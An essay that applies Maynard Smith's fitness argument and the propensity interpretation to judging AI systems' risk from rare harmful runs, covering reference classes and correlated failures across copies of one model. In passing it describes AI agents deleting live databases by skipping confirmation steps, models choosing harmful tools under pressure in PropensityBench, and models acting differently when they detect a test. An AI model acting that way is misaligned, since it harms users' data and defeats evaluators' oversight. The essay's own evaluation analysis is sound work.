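# Judging an AI system's risk from its propensities or from single incidents: Maynard Smith's argument about fitness

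## Maynard Smith's argument and how it might apply to an AI system

In his textbook *Evolutionary Genetics*, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith (1998) imagined that the first human infant with a gene for levitation was killed by lightning in its pram. The death, he wrote, "would not prove the new genotype to have low fitness". It would show only that the child was unlucky. Fitness in his sense is a property of a class of organisms rather than of any single member.

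People who test AI systems face a similar problem. A developer may run a system millions of times, and in a handful of those runs it may do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's data or getting round a security control. An evaluator then has to decide how much a harmful run reveals about the system and how much of it was chance. Maynard Smith's argument, if it extends from biology to AI systems, would be a reason not to infer much from one such run. Whether it does extend that far is an open question, because an AI system is not an organism.

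### Fitness and the single life

In population genetics, fitness is the expected number of offspring of organisms of a given type in a given environment. An expected number is an average in which each possible result is weighted by its probability. Maynard Smith gave general readers nearly the same definition of fitness in *Genes and Memes*, a 1982 review of a book by Richard Dawkins, and warned them that the technical word is only loosely connected with the everyday one. The textbook gives an example for a species whose generations do not overlap. An organism of type A survives to breed with probability 2/3, and each survivor passes five gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation, so the fitness of A is 5 × 2/3, or 10/3. An organism of type B survives with probability 1/2, and each survivor passes on four gametes, so the fitness of B is 2, or 0.6 relative to A.

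Ten thirds is an average, and no single organism leaves that many offspring. A third of the As die without offspring, although A is the fitter type. If the fates of one A and one B are independent, there is a one in six chance (1/3 × 1/2) that the A dies without offspring and the B breeds. An observer who saw only that pair would wrongly conclude that B was the fitter type.

A beneficial new mutation usually dies out early. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, recount the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane's classic result that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* escapes extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*. A mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by one per cent therefore disappears about 98 times out of 100.

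What happened in one life is the realised outcome: five offspring, say, or none. The philosopher Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, keeps this count apart from two other quantities that biologists also call fitness. One is a statistic, such as the mean count over the organisms that somebody observed. The other is the underlying value for the type, which nobody observes directly and which the statistic estimates. For an AI system the corresponding quantities would be the result of one run, the failure rate in a test of ten thousand runs, and the true probability of failure that the test was meant to find. (Philosophers also dispute whether a single organism has a fitness of its own, a question that belongs to the defence of Maynard Smith's argument.)

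Every average needs a reference class, the set of cases it covers. Maynard Smith used short sight to show that the same trait can have different fitness in different environments. In his lifetime, he observed, short-sighted people had high fitness because they were less likely to serve in the military and come under fire, while among hunter-gatherers they would probably have had low fitness. He added that a biologist may define fitness over a whole set of environments, each with its own probability. This looser definition suits AI systems better because they rarely do only one job.

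### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Writers on AI safety distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. In their example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists the two separately, with offensive hacking skill among the capabilities and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways among the propensities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), nobody can judge how likely a dangerous capability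 is to cause harm without assessing the system's propensity to use it.

An evaluator can learn much more about a capability than about a propensity from a single run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. One clear performance is strong evidence of competence, unless it was a lucky guess. If anyone had seen the infant hover above its pram even once, that would have settled whether it could levitate, even if lightning struck it afterwards. A propensity is a matter of how often a system does something, which can't be worked out from a single event without knowing how many times the event could have happened.

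*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model "can do" from what it "would do". Each scenario gives a model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn the model against the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool then returns an error each time the model calls it correctly, while the researchers add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because either tool could in principle complete the task, the model's choice reflects its inclination more than its skill.

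OpenAI's o4-mini model chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the rate rose to 59.3%, nearly four times as high. As with the short-sighted soldier, the rate depends on the conditions, so saying that the model misbehaves "16% of the time" means little without stating them. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the model.

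Other researchers treat a propensity as a position on a scale, which they infer from many answers. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more of a capability helps with a task, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. They offer a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15 against $10 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot and a timid one takes the sure thing, and both do worse than they could. The probability of success is therefore a hill, which the researchers build by multiplying two S-shaped curves:

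P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and θ is the system's propensity. The lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well are l and u, and a sets how steep the sides are.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated propensities on one set of tasks and found that they predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The argument from fitness needs a result of this kind, because if a system's tendencies did not carry over from one task to the next, an evaluator would have no stable class-level property to estimate. The evidence so far comes from mild traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since extended the method to further traits from psychological research on AI. Below,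 "propensity" means a system's tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, expressed as a probability.

### From genotype to model

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that deletes old files from its customers' servers, and in one run the agent deletes a live database. Maynard Smith's case corresponds to the company's as follows.

| In the levitation case | In an AI system | In the example |
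|---|---|---|
| The genotype | The model's fixed weights and the software around them | One released version of the file-clearing agent |
| The environment | The distribution of tasks | The mix of servers and requests that customers bring |
| The individual infant | One run | One clean-up of one server |
| The early death | A harmful run | The deletion of the database |
| Fitness | The propensity to finish a run without harm | The probability that a clean-up does no damage |

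A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. They stay the same from run to run, as a genotype stays the same from carrier to carrier. But an AI system's genotype includes more than its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain that in an agent, the surrounding software (the "scaffold") gathers information for the model, structures its planning and turns its text into actions. They argue that a bare model's answers to questions about a situation are therefore a poor guide to what an agent with the same weights would do in it. On this mapping, two products that share a model but have different scaffolds are two genotypes, so a failure rate measured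 for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The choice of environment needs the same care. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test samples a different environment from real use. A low failure rate in the laboratory may then be a misleading guide to real use, just as a soldier's fitness would be a misleading guide to a hunter-gatherer's.

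Other writers map biology onto AI differently. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a program in which the weights are the genome and the text sampled from them is the phenotype, the organism's expressed form. A sampling error affects that one organism, and its offspring do not inherit it, which is close to the mapping used here, though the paper also describes the reverse arrangement. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a modified model corresponds to an offspring and one cycle of improvement to a generation, so a single run has no counterpart of its own. That scheme suits a study of how developers select among models, but judging one bad run requires treating the run as the individual.

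The comparison borrows from biology only the relation between the average of a type and what happens to one member. It does not extend to natural selection, because an AI system's runs do not reproduce.

### Where the comparison may fail

Lightning suits Maynard Smith's argument because the child's death has nothing to do with the gene. The child is lying in its pram, so levitation didn't carry it up into the storm. If the child had instead floated out of the pram and into a power line, it would still be a single death, but it would be evidence about the gene, because the gene helped to cause it.

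An AI system's failure can come from an outside accident or from the system itself. An agent may delete a database because a customer labelled the server wrongly, which is something like the lightning in Maynard Smith's example. It may also delete the database because it skipped a confirmation step to finish sooner, in which case the cause lies in the system. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that can assign staff well but does so unfairly because of a gender or age bias, so the failure comes from its tendencies rather than a lack of ability. Even the chance element in a run is partly internal, since a language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from probabilities that its weights determine. A harmful pick can therefore be unlucky and still reflect the system's propensities.

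The other weak point is that copies of a model are far more alike than carriers of one gene. Two people with the levitation gene would differ in thousands of other genes and in their upbringing, while two copies of a model have identical weights. Clones are a closer biological parallel, such as the genetically identical aphids Maynard Smith mentions in his review, which descend by virgin birth from a single female. But as Abrams points out, even clones meet different fates when their circumstances differ, so the distinction between a type's propensities and a single outcome still applies.

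The likeness between copies of a model changes what a failure can mean, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy and the same unusual request may trigger it in thousands of places. Lightning that strikes one infant's pram, by contrast, does not affect the other carriers of the infant's gene. Likeness also lets evaluators measure how often a model fails by running it repeatedly with the same weights, scaffold and query, as many times as the budget allows. Biologists cannot rerun an infant's life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* article reports that some philosophers think the fitness of a single individual cannot be observed.

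### Evidence and action

Maynard Smith's argument is about what one death shows about a genotype. It doesn't cover what to do next, which a population geneticist seldom has to decide. Someone responsible for an AI system has to work out both what a rare failure shows about the system and how to respond when a further failure would be irreversible.

The right response to a failure depends on how much harm it could do, as well as on what it shows about the system. A company may have good reason to think that its agent deletes a live database once in a million runs and that the one deletion it saw was bad luck. It can reasonably keep running the agent if every customer keeps backups, but the same estimate might justify switching the agent off if it controlled equipment whose failure would kill people. A failure may also expose a plain defect whose repair can wait until next month, because the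 harm is small and easy to put right.

Policy documents already treat irreversibility as a separate factor in judging risk. The European Commission's chapter lists difficulty of reversal among the features that help identify a systemic risk, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Better estimates of a system's propensities would ease that dilemma, but they alone cannot settle how much risk of a permanent loss people should accept.

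## Why fitness is separated from what happens to one organism

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864 to describe natural selection, before fitness had any exact definition. Darwin adopted the phrase in the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species*. Biologists then had to say which organisms were the fittest, and often did so by counting offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist C.H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

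### The tautology problem

If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. It can't explain why dark moths replaced light ones in sooty woods, since it would have been just as true if light moths had replaced dark ones. Opponents of natural selection have long used this tautology to argue that Darwin's theory has no content.

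Defining fitness by counting also makes it impossible to separate fitness from luck. Hansen (2018), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Biology*, uses the moths as an example. Birds might take 1% of the dark moths resting on branches and 2% of the light ones, which are easier to see, so the two types have survival fitnesses of 99% and 98%. But in a small wood with ten moths of each type, birds might happen to eat one dark moth and no light ones. Counting survivors would then make the light moths fitter in that wood. A biologist would rather say that the dark moths were fitter and that the result was due to drift, the part of evolution that comes from chance, but this requires fitness and outcome to be different things.

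### Scriven's twins and the propensity interpretation

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined twins with the same genes, bodies and surroundings. One dies childless in an accident and the other lives to have children. *Fitness and the Twins* (Sober 2019) reports that the accident was a bomb or a falling tree in Scriven's version and became lightning in later ones. It seems absurd to call the survivor fitter. But if the twins were equally fit and left different numbers of offspring, fitness must be something other than the number of offspring. Maynard Smith makes the same point with his levitating infant, without a twin for comparison.

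Robert Brandon (1978) and, independently, Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed that an organism's fitness is its probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment. Philosophers call this view the propensity interpretation of fitness. Ordinary objects have dispositions too. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf, and if it breaks when dropped, its fragility helps explain why. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, compare fitter organisms to sturdier glasses, which tend to break less often than fragile ones.

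Brandon also gave the disposition a number, the expected number of offspring:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here O is the organism, E is its environment, each Qᵢ is a number of offspring that it might leave, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability that it leaves that number. Suppose each of Scriven's twins had a probability of 0.5 of leaving no offspring, 0.25 of leaving two and 0.25 of leaving four. The sum is 0 + 0.5 + 1, so each twin had a fitness of 1.5, although one left none and the other may have left four. (Later writers objected that an average is too crude a measure, because the variance in offspring number also affects which type spreads.)

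Separating fitness from what happens to one organism removes the tautology. Brandon's principle of natural selection holds that if one organism is better adapted than another to their environment, it will *probably* leave more offspring there. A fitter organism can therefore leave fewer offspring without contradiction, and a claim that dark moths are fitter than light ones in sooty woods can turn out to be false.

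### Realised, measured and underlying fitness

Not everyone accepts that fitness explains evolution the way fragility explains a breakage. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, hold that the kind of fitness biologists use for prediction "is a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". Abrams, who distinguishes between realised, measured and underlying fitness, agrees about one kind and disagrees about another.

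One of his examples is a study of women in a single human population. The number of children each woman had in her lifetime was a realised outcome. From these counts, the researchers calculated how reproductive success varied with traits such as height and cholesterol level. This gave them a statistic about the women they had observed, which they used to estimate an underlying relationship in the population that they could not observe directly.

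In a large sample, the measured average is usually close to the underlying value, but the two can differ. Abrams imagines an annual plant whose seeds travel on the wind, with two variants of a gene that affects its roots. By chance, only the seeds with two copies of the first variant land where they can germinate one year, and only the seeds with two copies of the second do in another year. The type with the higher measured fitness in one year therefore has the lower in the other. The plants and the character of their environment have not changed, so the selection pressure is the same in both years. Abrams concludes that the measured average only describes what happened, while the underlying value can reasonably count as a cause.

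An evaluator of AI systems can leave the question of causes open, but still needs to distinguish a system's propensities from what happens in particular runs. If a new version of an agent has fewer harmful runs in a month than the old one, the developers may have improved it, or it may have been lucky in the tasks it got that month, as a plant is lucky when its seeds land in good places.

### Does an individual have a fitness?

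Mills and Beatty held that each organism has its own propensity to reproduce, and that the fitness of a trait is the average of the propensities of the organisms that have it. Maynard Smith instead attributed fitness to a class of organisms, as most evolutionary biologists do. Hansen writes that biologists may talk about an individual organism's fitness, but that it "has no formal role in the theory".

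Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, defended the priority of traits in 2013 and again in his paper on the twins. He accepts that a trait's fitness equals the average fitness of its bearers but denies that the individual values come first, mainly because they are almost always unknowable. An organism lives once, and estimating its fitness from that one life is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. A trait's fitness is easier to estimate because a trait usually has many bearers. Similarly, if somebody tosses 1,000 different coins once each, the share of heads is a good estimate of their average bias, even if every coin has a different bias. The standard deviation of that share, a measure of how far it typically differs from the true average, is at most 1/(2√n) for n coins. That maximum is about 0.016 for 1,000 coins and 0.5 for one coin.

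Sober allows that a single organism's fitness can sometimes be assessed. An organism with a gene that is sure to kill it before it can breed has a fitness of zero, and a biologist can know this before it dies. In principle, a biologist could also assess an organism's fitness by cloning it many times and rearing the clones in identical environments. A type with only one member may be measurable from data on similar types. If a survey groups songbirds by their number of feathers, and survival in ten of the eleven groups follows a straight line, the line gives an estimate for the remaining group even if it contains a single bird.

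Pence and Ramsey argue that biologists use "trait fitness" in two senses, either for the average fitness of a trait's bearers or for a prediction of how common the trait will become. The first is derived from individual fitness and the second includes it as a component, so both need an account of individual fitness. Their own account considers every line of descent that an organism might found, weights each by its probability, and follows the size of the descendant population over an unlimited time. Sober replies that this requires information that is largely unavailable. In a further paper, *Is Organismic Fitness at the Basis of Evolutionary Theory?* (2015), Pence and Ramsey maintain that the fitness of organisms underlies both the concept and the measurement of evolutionary change.

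Some philosophers accept that both individual organisms and types of organisms can have fitness. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, ascribes the propensity to "organisms or types of organisms". Mayne, in *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, thinks the concept requires individual fitness, because a trait can spread only if the organisms that have it reproduce. He sees no need for a single formula that derives trait fitness from individual fitness in every case.

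The disagreement matters less for Maynard Smith's purpose than it may seem, because both positions support the conclusion that a single death is poor evidence about a genotype. Pence and Ramsey do not claim that one lifetime reveals an organism's fitness, and Sober does not need to deny that the organism had a fitness.

Sober's view raises a problem for Maynard Smith's use of the word "unlucky". If the twin killed by lightning was unlucky, then the survivor was lucky that it missed her, and her number of children overstates her fitness as much as her sister's childlessness understates it. "Every organism is either lucky or unlucky, I guess," Sober writes, and a biologist who excluded every organism affected by luck would have no data left. Biologists therefore have to include the lightning deaths in the average. The same applies to an AI system's record. An evaluator who excludes a harmful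 run as a fluke should also exclude the runs in which the system made the same mistake but happened to do no damage, and those are much harder to find.

### What a probability means for one life

Describing an organism's propensity assumes that probabilities apply to a single life. Lightning either kills the infant in the pram or doesn't, and it is not obvious what a 0.001 probability of that death could refer to.

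It might refer to a long-run frequency, the share of such infants that lightning would kill over an endless series of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why few philosophers of biology like this answer. Environments and genes change, so the actual frequencies may vary widely, and they would reach the long-run value only if conditions stayed stable. Small numbers also matter a great deal in evolution, as when a few individuals found a new population, and a long-run frequency describes a short run poorly. The frequency also needs an explanation, and if some further tendency in the organisms produces it, that tendency is what we were trying to identify.

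The alternative is an objective chance, a probability that is a fact about the world in a particular case. Brandon and Scott Carson defended such chances in 1996 and compared them with those of quantum mechanics. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no independent evidence that quantum events account for most differences in fitness, or that animal behaviour is irreducibly random rather than merely hard to predict.

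Abrams takes the difficulty further. Cloned plants in apparently identical plots grow differently, and he attributes this to tiny differences in soil and water that an observer could in principle trace. Once all such details are fixed, almost nothing is left to chance. An infant lying in that exact spot under that cloud was practically certain to die. Its individual propensity is then no different from what actually happened, and Scriven's distinction between fitness and outcome disappears.

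This is a serious objection to assigning fitness to individuals, but types can still have fitness. Abrams suggests defining a type's fitness over the possible organisms of that type in the circumstances their environment could present, with each combination weighted by its probability. The details that determine what happens to one infant vary across these combinations.

Mayne uses a model of Sober's to show how probabilities can be objective even if every detailed situation has only one possible result:

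p = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

A broad description, such as "an infant in a pram on a stormy day", covers n exact physical situations. Each situation has a probability q of being the actual one and a probability r of ending in death. In a deterministic world, r is always 0 or 1. Suppose there are a thousand equally probable situations and lightning kills the infant in one of them. Then p, the overall probability of death, is 0.001, although chance plays no part once the situation is fixed. The argument's weak point is where the q values come from. Sober treats them as basic quantities, as physicists treat mass, and thinks people are justified in believing in them because independent measurements agree.

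A more technical worry concerns the theory of propensities that the philosopher Karl Popper put forward in 1959. Moisture in a cloud has a tendency to cause rain an hour later. The rules of probability also give a probability for the earlier moisture given the rain, but rain has no tendency to cause moisture in the past, so propensities seem to break the rules. Mayne answers that only some conditional probabilities measure propensities. He argues that the propensity interpretation of fitness needs objective probabilities and causes, but not Popper's theory.

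This objection is easier to answer for language models than for organisms. A model's weights and settings fix the probability that a given query will produce a harmful answer, even before anyone sends it. Running that query repeatedly corresponds to Sober's case of clones in identical environments. But the weights do not determine which queries customers will send. To calculate a failure rate in use, the evaluator still needs the q values, which depend on the range of cases the rate is supposed to cover.

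### The reference-class problem

Every organism belongs to many classes. A moth may be light-coloured, large and late to hatch, and each of these classes may have a different survival rate. It is then hard to decide which rate applies to that moth, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem.

The average fitness of a class need not be the fitness of any particular member. Sober supposes that 30% of the light-coloured young moths on dark trees survive to breed. If each of these moths therefore had a fitness of 0.3, they would all be equally fit, although they must differ in many ways that affect survival. He shows that this reasoning leads to an absurdity in a population where each animal has trait A1 or A2, and also B1 or B2. If animals that share a trait always had the same fitness, an animal with A1 and B1 would be as fit as one with A1 and B2, because both have A1, and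 as fit as one with A2 and B1, because both have B1. An animal with A2 and B2 shares a trait with each of those last two, so it would be as fit as they are. Every animal in the population would then be equally fit, and selection could never favour one trait over another.

Narrowing the class until its members are alike in every respect does not help, because the class shrinks to a single organism, which gives only one outcome, like a single coin toss. If one twin had been standing on a mountain top and the other at its foot, lightning would have been a greater danger to the first, and a biologist might well say that their environments differed. Even side by side, the twins stood in slightly different places. Sober thinks there is no uniquely correct answer to whether two such organisms share an environment, so the premise that the twins were equally fit depends on how one draws the boundary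 between environments.

The same question applies to Maynard Smith's argument. The infant belonged both to the class of people with the levitation gene and to the class of infants left outdoors in a thunderstorm, and its death is weak evidence about the first class. An evaluator also can't assume that the feature defining a class causes the class's average result. Sober has pointed out that a trait with no effect has the same average success as a useful trait if the two are always inherited together. Mayne answers that this success still reflects a propensity of the whole population, including the link between the two traits. On either view, the high average would be no reason to credit the trait that has no effect.

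Abrams offers the most useful reply to the charge that the choice of class is arbitrary. Researchers working with one collection of human genetic data divided it into seven populations for some analyses and 39 for others, partly because different statistical tests require populations of different sizes. The period matters too, since a population meets a wider range of conditions in a century than in a year. These choices change the answer. But once a researcher has fixed the population, the period and the environment, the underlying fitness is a fact about the world, however it is measured. Researchers choose which of many objective fitnesses to study based on their research question.

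That reply rules out the idea that any number will do, but researchers must still justify the question they chose. Some classes are easy to dismiss, such as one defined by a mammal's exact pattern of hair follicles. Pence and Ramsey observe that every mammal has its own pattern, but that this doesn't mean selection distinguishes between every two mammals. A good class groups cases by differences that matter to the outcome and still has enough members to average over.

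### Choosing a class for an AI system

The company with the file-clearing agent has to make the same choice. Suppose its agent has carried out a million clean-ups and deleted one live database. The company could report a failure rate of one in a million. If only 2,000 of the clean-ups were on servers that held a live database, the other 998,000 could not have failed in this way, and the rate among those that could is one in 2,000. If a customer had mislabelled the server where the deletion happened, and only 20 of the 2,000 clean-ups were on servers with misleading labels, the rate among those is one in 20.

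All three figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The first suits an insurer who wants to know how many databases the agent will delete next year, if the mix of servers stays the same. A customer about to run the agent on a database server should ask for the second. The third may help an engineer find the cause, although a rate based on one failure in 20 runs is very uncertain. Real incidents can also look rare or common depending on the class chosen.

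None of the three figures is the agent's propensity. Sober calls differences in reproductive success "defeasible evidence" of selection, meaning evidence that further facts could overturn. He notes that two coins with different biases can land heads equally often in a series of tosses. Two agents with equally clean records may also differ in how likely they are to delete a database. An evaluator learns about the propensity from the record, and the record's value as evidence depends on whether its runs resemble future runs.

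An evaluator therefore has to say which class a failure rate covers and why that class suits the decision, preferably before counting the failures. Someone who picks the class afterwards can make the same deletion look like a one-in-a-million accident or like a tendency that shows up one time in twenty.

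## Variance and extinction in evolutionary theory

Biologists have known since the 1950s that a genotype's expected number of offspring, the measure Maynard Smith used to judge it, can mislead. Two types with the same average can have very different futures if one's results vary more, especially when bad luck strikes every member of a type at once. An evaluator who has chosen a class and estimated its failure rate could be misled in the same way by judging an AI system on that average.

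### Same average, fewer descendants

Brandon gave a simple example in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Type *a* leaves two offspring every year. Type *b* leaves one in odd-numbered years and three in even-numbered years, so it also averages two. Suppose that each type starts with one organism and that parents die after reproducing. After ten years there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, organisms of type *a* and only 3⁵, or 243, of type *b*. (The Encyclopedia prints 512 for *a*, which is the figure after nine doublings.)

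The ordinary average hides this difference because it adds the yearly numbers, while a population multiplies them. Over two years *a* grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and *b* by a factor of 1 × 3 = 3. The average that suits multiplication is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* growth factors. It is 2 for *a* and √3, or about 1.73, for *b*. When the numbers do not vary too widely, a simple formula comes close to it:

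geometric mean ≈ mean − variance / (2 × mean)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Type *b* is always one offspring above or below its mean of two, so its variance is 1 and the formula gives 2 − 1/4, or 1.75. The formula follows from the first terms of a series that Pence and Ramsey give for the logarithm of the geometric mean. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, uses the shorter expression "mean minus half the variance", which is accurate only when the mean is close to one and would give 1.5 for *b*.

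Sober also shows that the disadvantage can appear within a single generation. In his example, a population has two steady organisms, which leave two offspring each, and two variable ones, which either both leave one or both leave three, with equal probability. The next generation has four steady organisms and either two or six variable ones. The expected number of variable organisms is also four, but their expected share of the population is the average of 2/6 and 6/10, or about 47%, down from 50%. A good year raises their share by less than a bad year lowers it, because the extra offspring also enlarge the population.

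### Bad luck that averages out

In the 1970s the population geneticist John Gillespie studied the effects of chance events that strike each organism independently. One of his examples, as Sober reports it, is a bird whose nests each have a one in ten chance of escaping predators. If the bird lays ten eggs in one nest, it has a 90% chance of no offspring and a 10% chance of ten. If it lays five eggs in each of two nests, it has an 81% chance of none, an 18% chance of five and a 1% chance of ten. Both strategies average one offspring, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two.

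Gillespie found that selection favours the bird with two nests, but only slightly in a large population. For a population of constant size N, he put the effective fitness of a type at roughly

mean − variance / N

In a population of 100 birds, variance reduces the fitness of the one-nest strategy by 0.09 offspring and that of the two-nest strategy by 0.045. In a population of 10,000, it reduces the fitness of either strategy by less than 0.001. Shpak (2005), in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, considers this measure of fitness roughly accurate but doubts that it follows from Gillespie's derivation.

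N is the size of the whole population, including organisms of other types. Sober returns to his two variable organisms, this time with a separate coin toss for each. Their expected share falls from 50% to about 48%, a smaller drop than when they shared one toss. Among 100 steady organisms instead of two, they would lose on average only about a quarter of one per cent of their share.

A type with only a few members can die out by chance even in a large population. Haldane showed that a new mutation with advantage *s* survives with a probability of about 2*s*, which holds when the variance in offspring number is 1. More generally, as Smith and colleagues explain, the probability is about 2*s* divided by that variance. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has a 2% chance of becoming established if the variance is 1, and a 0.5% chance if the variance is 4.

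The difference between separate and shared luck can be written as a single formula. If a type has *n* members, each with variance σ² in its number of offspring, and the correlation between any two members is ρ, the variance of the type's average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With no correlation between the members' fortunes, the variance of their average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the type grows. With perfect correlation it stays at σ² however many members there are. In a group of 10,000, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the variance of the average about 500 times what it would be with no correlation.

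Correlation is therefore part of the theory of bet-hedging, in which organisms give up some average success to reduce risk. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe it as a trade-off between means, variances and correlations. Ten Brink et al. note that relatives have less need of other ways to spread risk if they differ enough that their success is only weakly correlated.

### A growing type that dies out

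Shared bad luck is most damaging when it can kill every member of a type. Suppose a type has a 0.9 probability of tripling in each generation and a 0.1 probability of losing every member. Its expected growth factor is high, at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but its probability of surviving ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and its probability of surviving fifty is about 0.005.

The expected number of descendants nevertheless keeps rising. After ten generations, a type that starts with one organism has about a 35% chance of having 59,049 descendants and about a 65% chance of having none, which gives an expected number of about 20,600. By the fiftieth generation, the type still exists in only about one case in 194, and the enormous expected number comes entirely from those cases.

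If the 10% risk instead falls on each organism separately, each still leaves three offspring with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, so the expected growth factor is again 2.7. But a line that starts with a single organism now has about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. Most of the danger comes in the first generation, because once there are three organisms, all three of their lines would have to die out. Each organism faces the same risk in both cases, so the difference in the type's long-term survival comes entirely from whether the organisms' risks are correlated.

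A type can also be heading for extinction even if no single year would destroy it. Sober takes an example from Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen in which a population grows by a factor of 1.1 in nine years out of ten, on average, and shrinks to 0.3 of its size in the other. The expected growth factor is 1.02, but the geometric mean is about 0.97, so the population will almost certainly dwindle away. If many such populations existed, a few would become huge and raise the average. Shpak and Proulx (2007) make the more general point that wide fluctuations can readily cause extinction even when mean fitness is high.

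### Fitness over an unlimited time

Pence and Ramsey wanted their long-run definition of individual fitness to handle such cases without a separate correction for each. In mathematical form, it is:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

Here ω is one possible population of descendants, Pr(ω) is its probability and φ(ω, t) is its size at time t. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition. Dividing by t gives the average growth per unit of time, and the exponential turns the result back into a growth factor. For Brandon's two types, with time in years, F equals the geometric mean, which is 2 for *a* and about 1.73 for *b*.

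If a type is certain to die out eventually, its F is zero. The type that triples or dies therefore has zero fitness, even though its expected growth factor is 2.7. It ranks below a type whose members always leave exactly one offspring each, which has an F of 1. Many people would accept that ranking over an unlimited time. It is less convincing over five generations, because the risky type has a 59% chance of surviving and would then have 243 descendants.

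The formula also works poorly when extinction is possible but not certain. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a constant chance of extinction, however small, makes F zero. Taken literally, the formula gives F = 0 for a line whose members die separately, although that line has a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. Pence and Ramsey assume that a population always has some chance of survival, which they admit is biologically unrealistic. They suggest treating a population as extinct when it falls below some small size, or adding random environmental variation to the model.

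Other critics doubt that any single formula could cover every case. Brandon's revision subtracted "some function" of the variance from the expected number of offspring, but a biologist can specify the function only after studying the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the list of necessary corrections is probably endless, because competitors can develop counter-strategies to each reproductive strategy. Higher variance can even be an advantage when average fitness is low. Pence and Ramsey offer one formula in place of this list, but they concede that it does not apply where selection depends on how crowded a population is, or where population sizes change chaotically. They refer readers to more advanced mathematics for those cases.

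The geometric mean is not a universal replacement either. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, writes that the slogan about selection maximising the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps". According to Sarkar (2024), in *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?*, two groups of philosophers reject it as the definition of fitness, though they disagree about its usefulness.

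Smith and colleagues show that the choice of fitness measure can change which strategy looks best. In their model of an annual plant, a seed either germinates or waits in the soil, and seeds that germinate in a drought year leave no offspring. One drought wipes out a type whose seeds all germinate every year. Holding some seeds back slows growth in good years but lets the type survive. The share of germinating seeds that maximises geometric mean fitness is higher than the share that gives a new type the best chance of taking over the population, because the geometric mean leaves out the risk that a small population will die out by chance.

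### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI model share any flaw in its weights, so they are vulnerable to shared-cause failure, in which many members of a class fail together because they have the same flaw or face the same event. A shared-cause failure also needs something that reaches many copies, such as a software update or a change in the instructions that every copy receives. If customers send unrelated requests and the software samples each answer separately, one copy can make a bad choice while the others do not.

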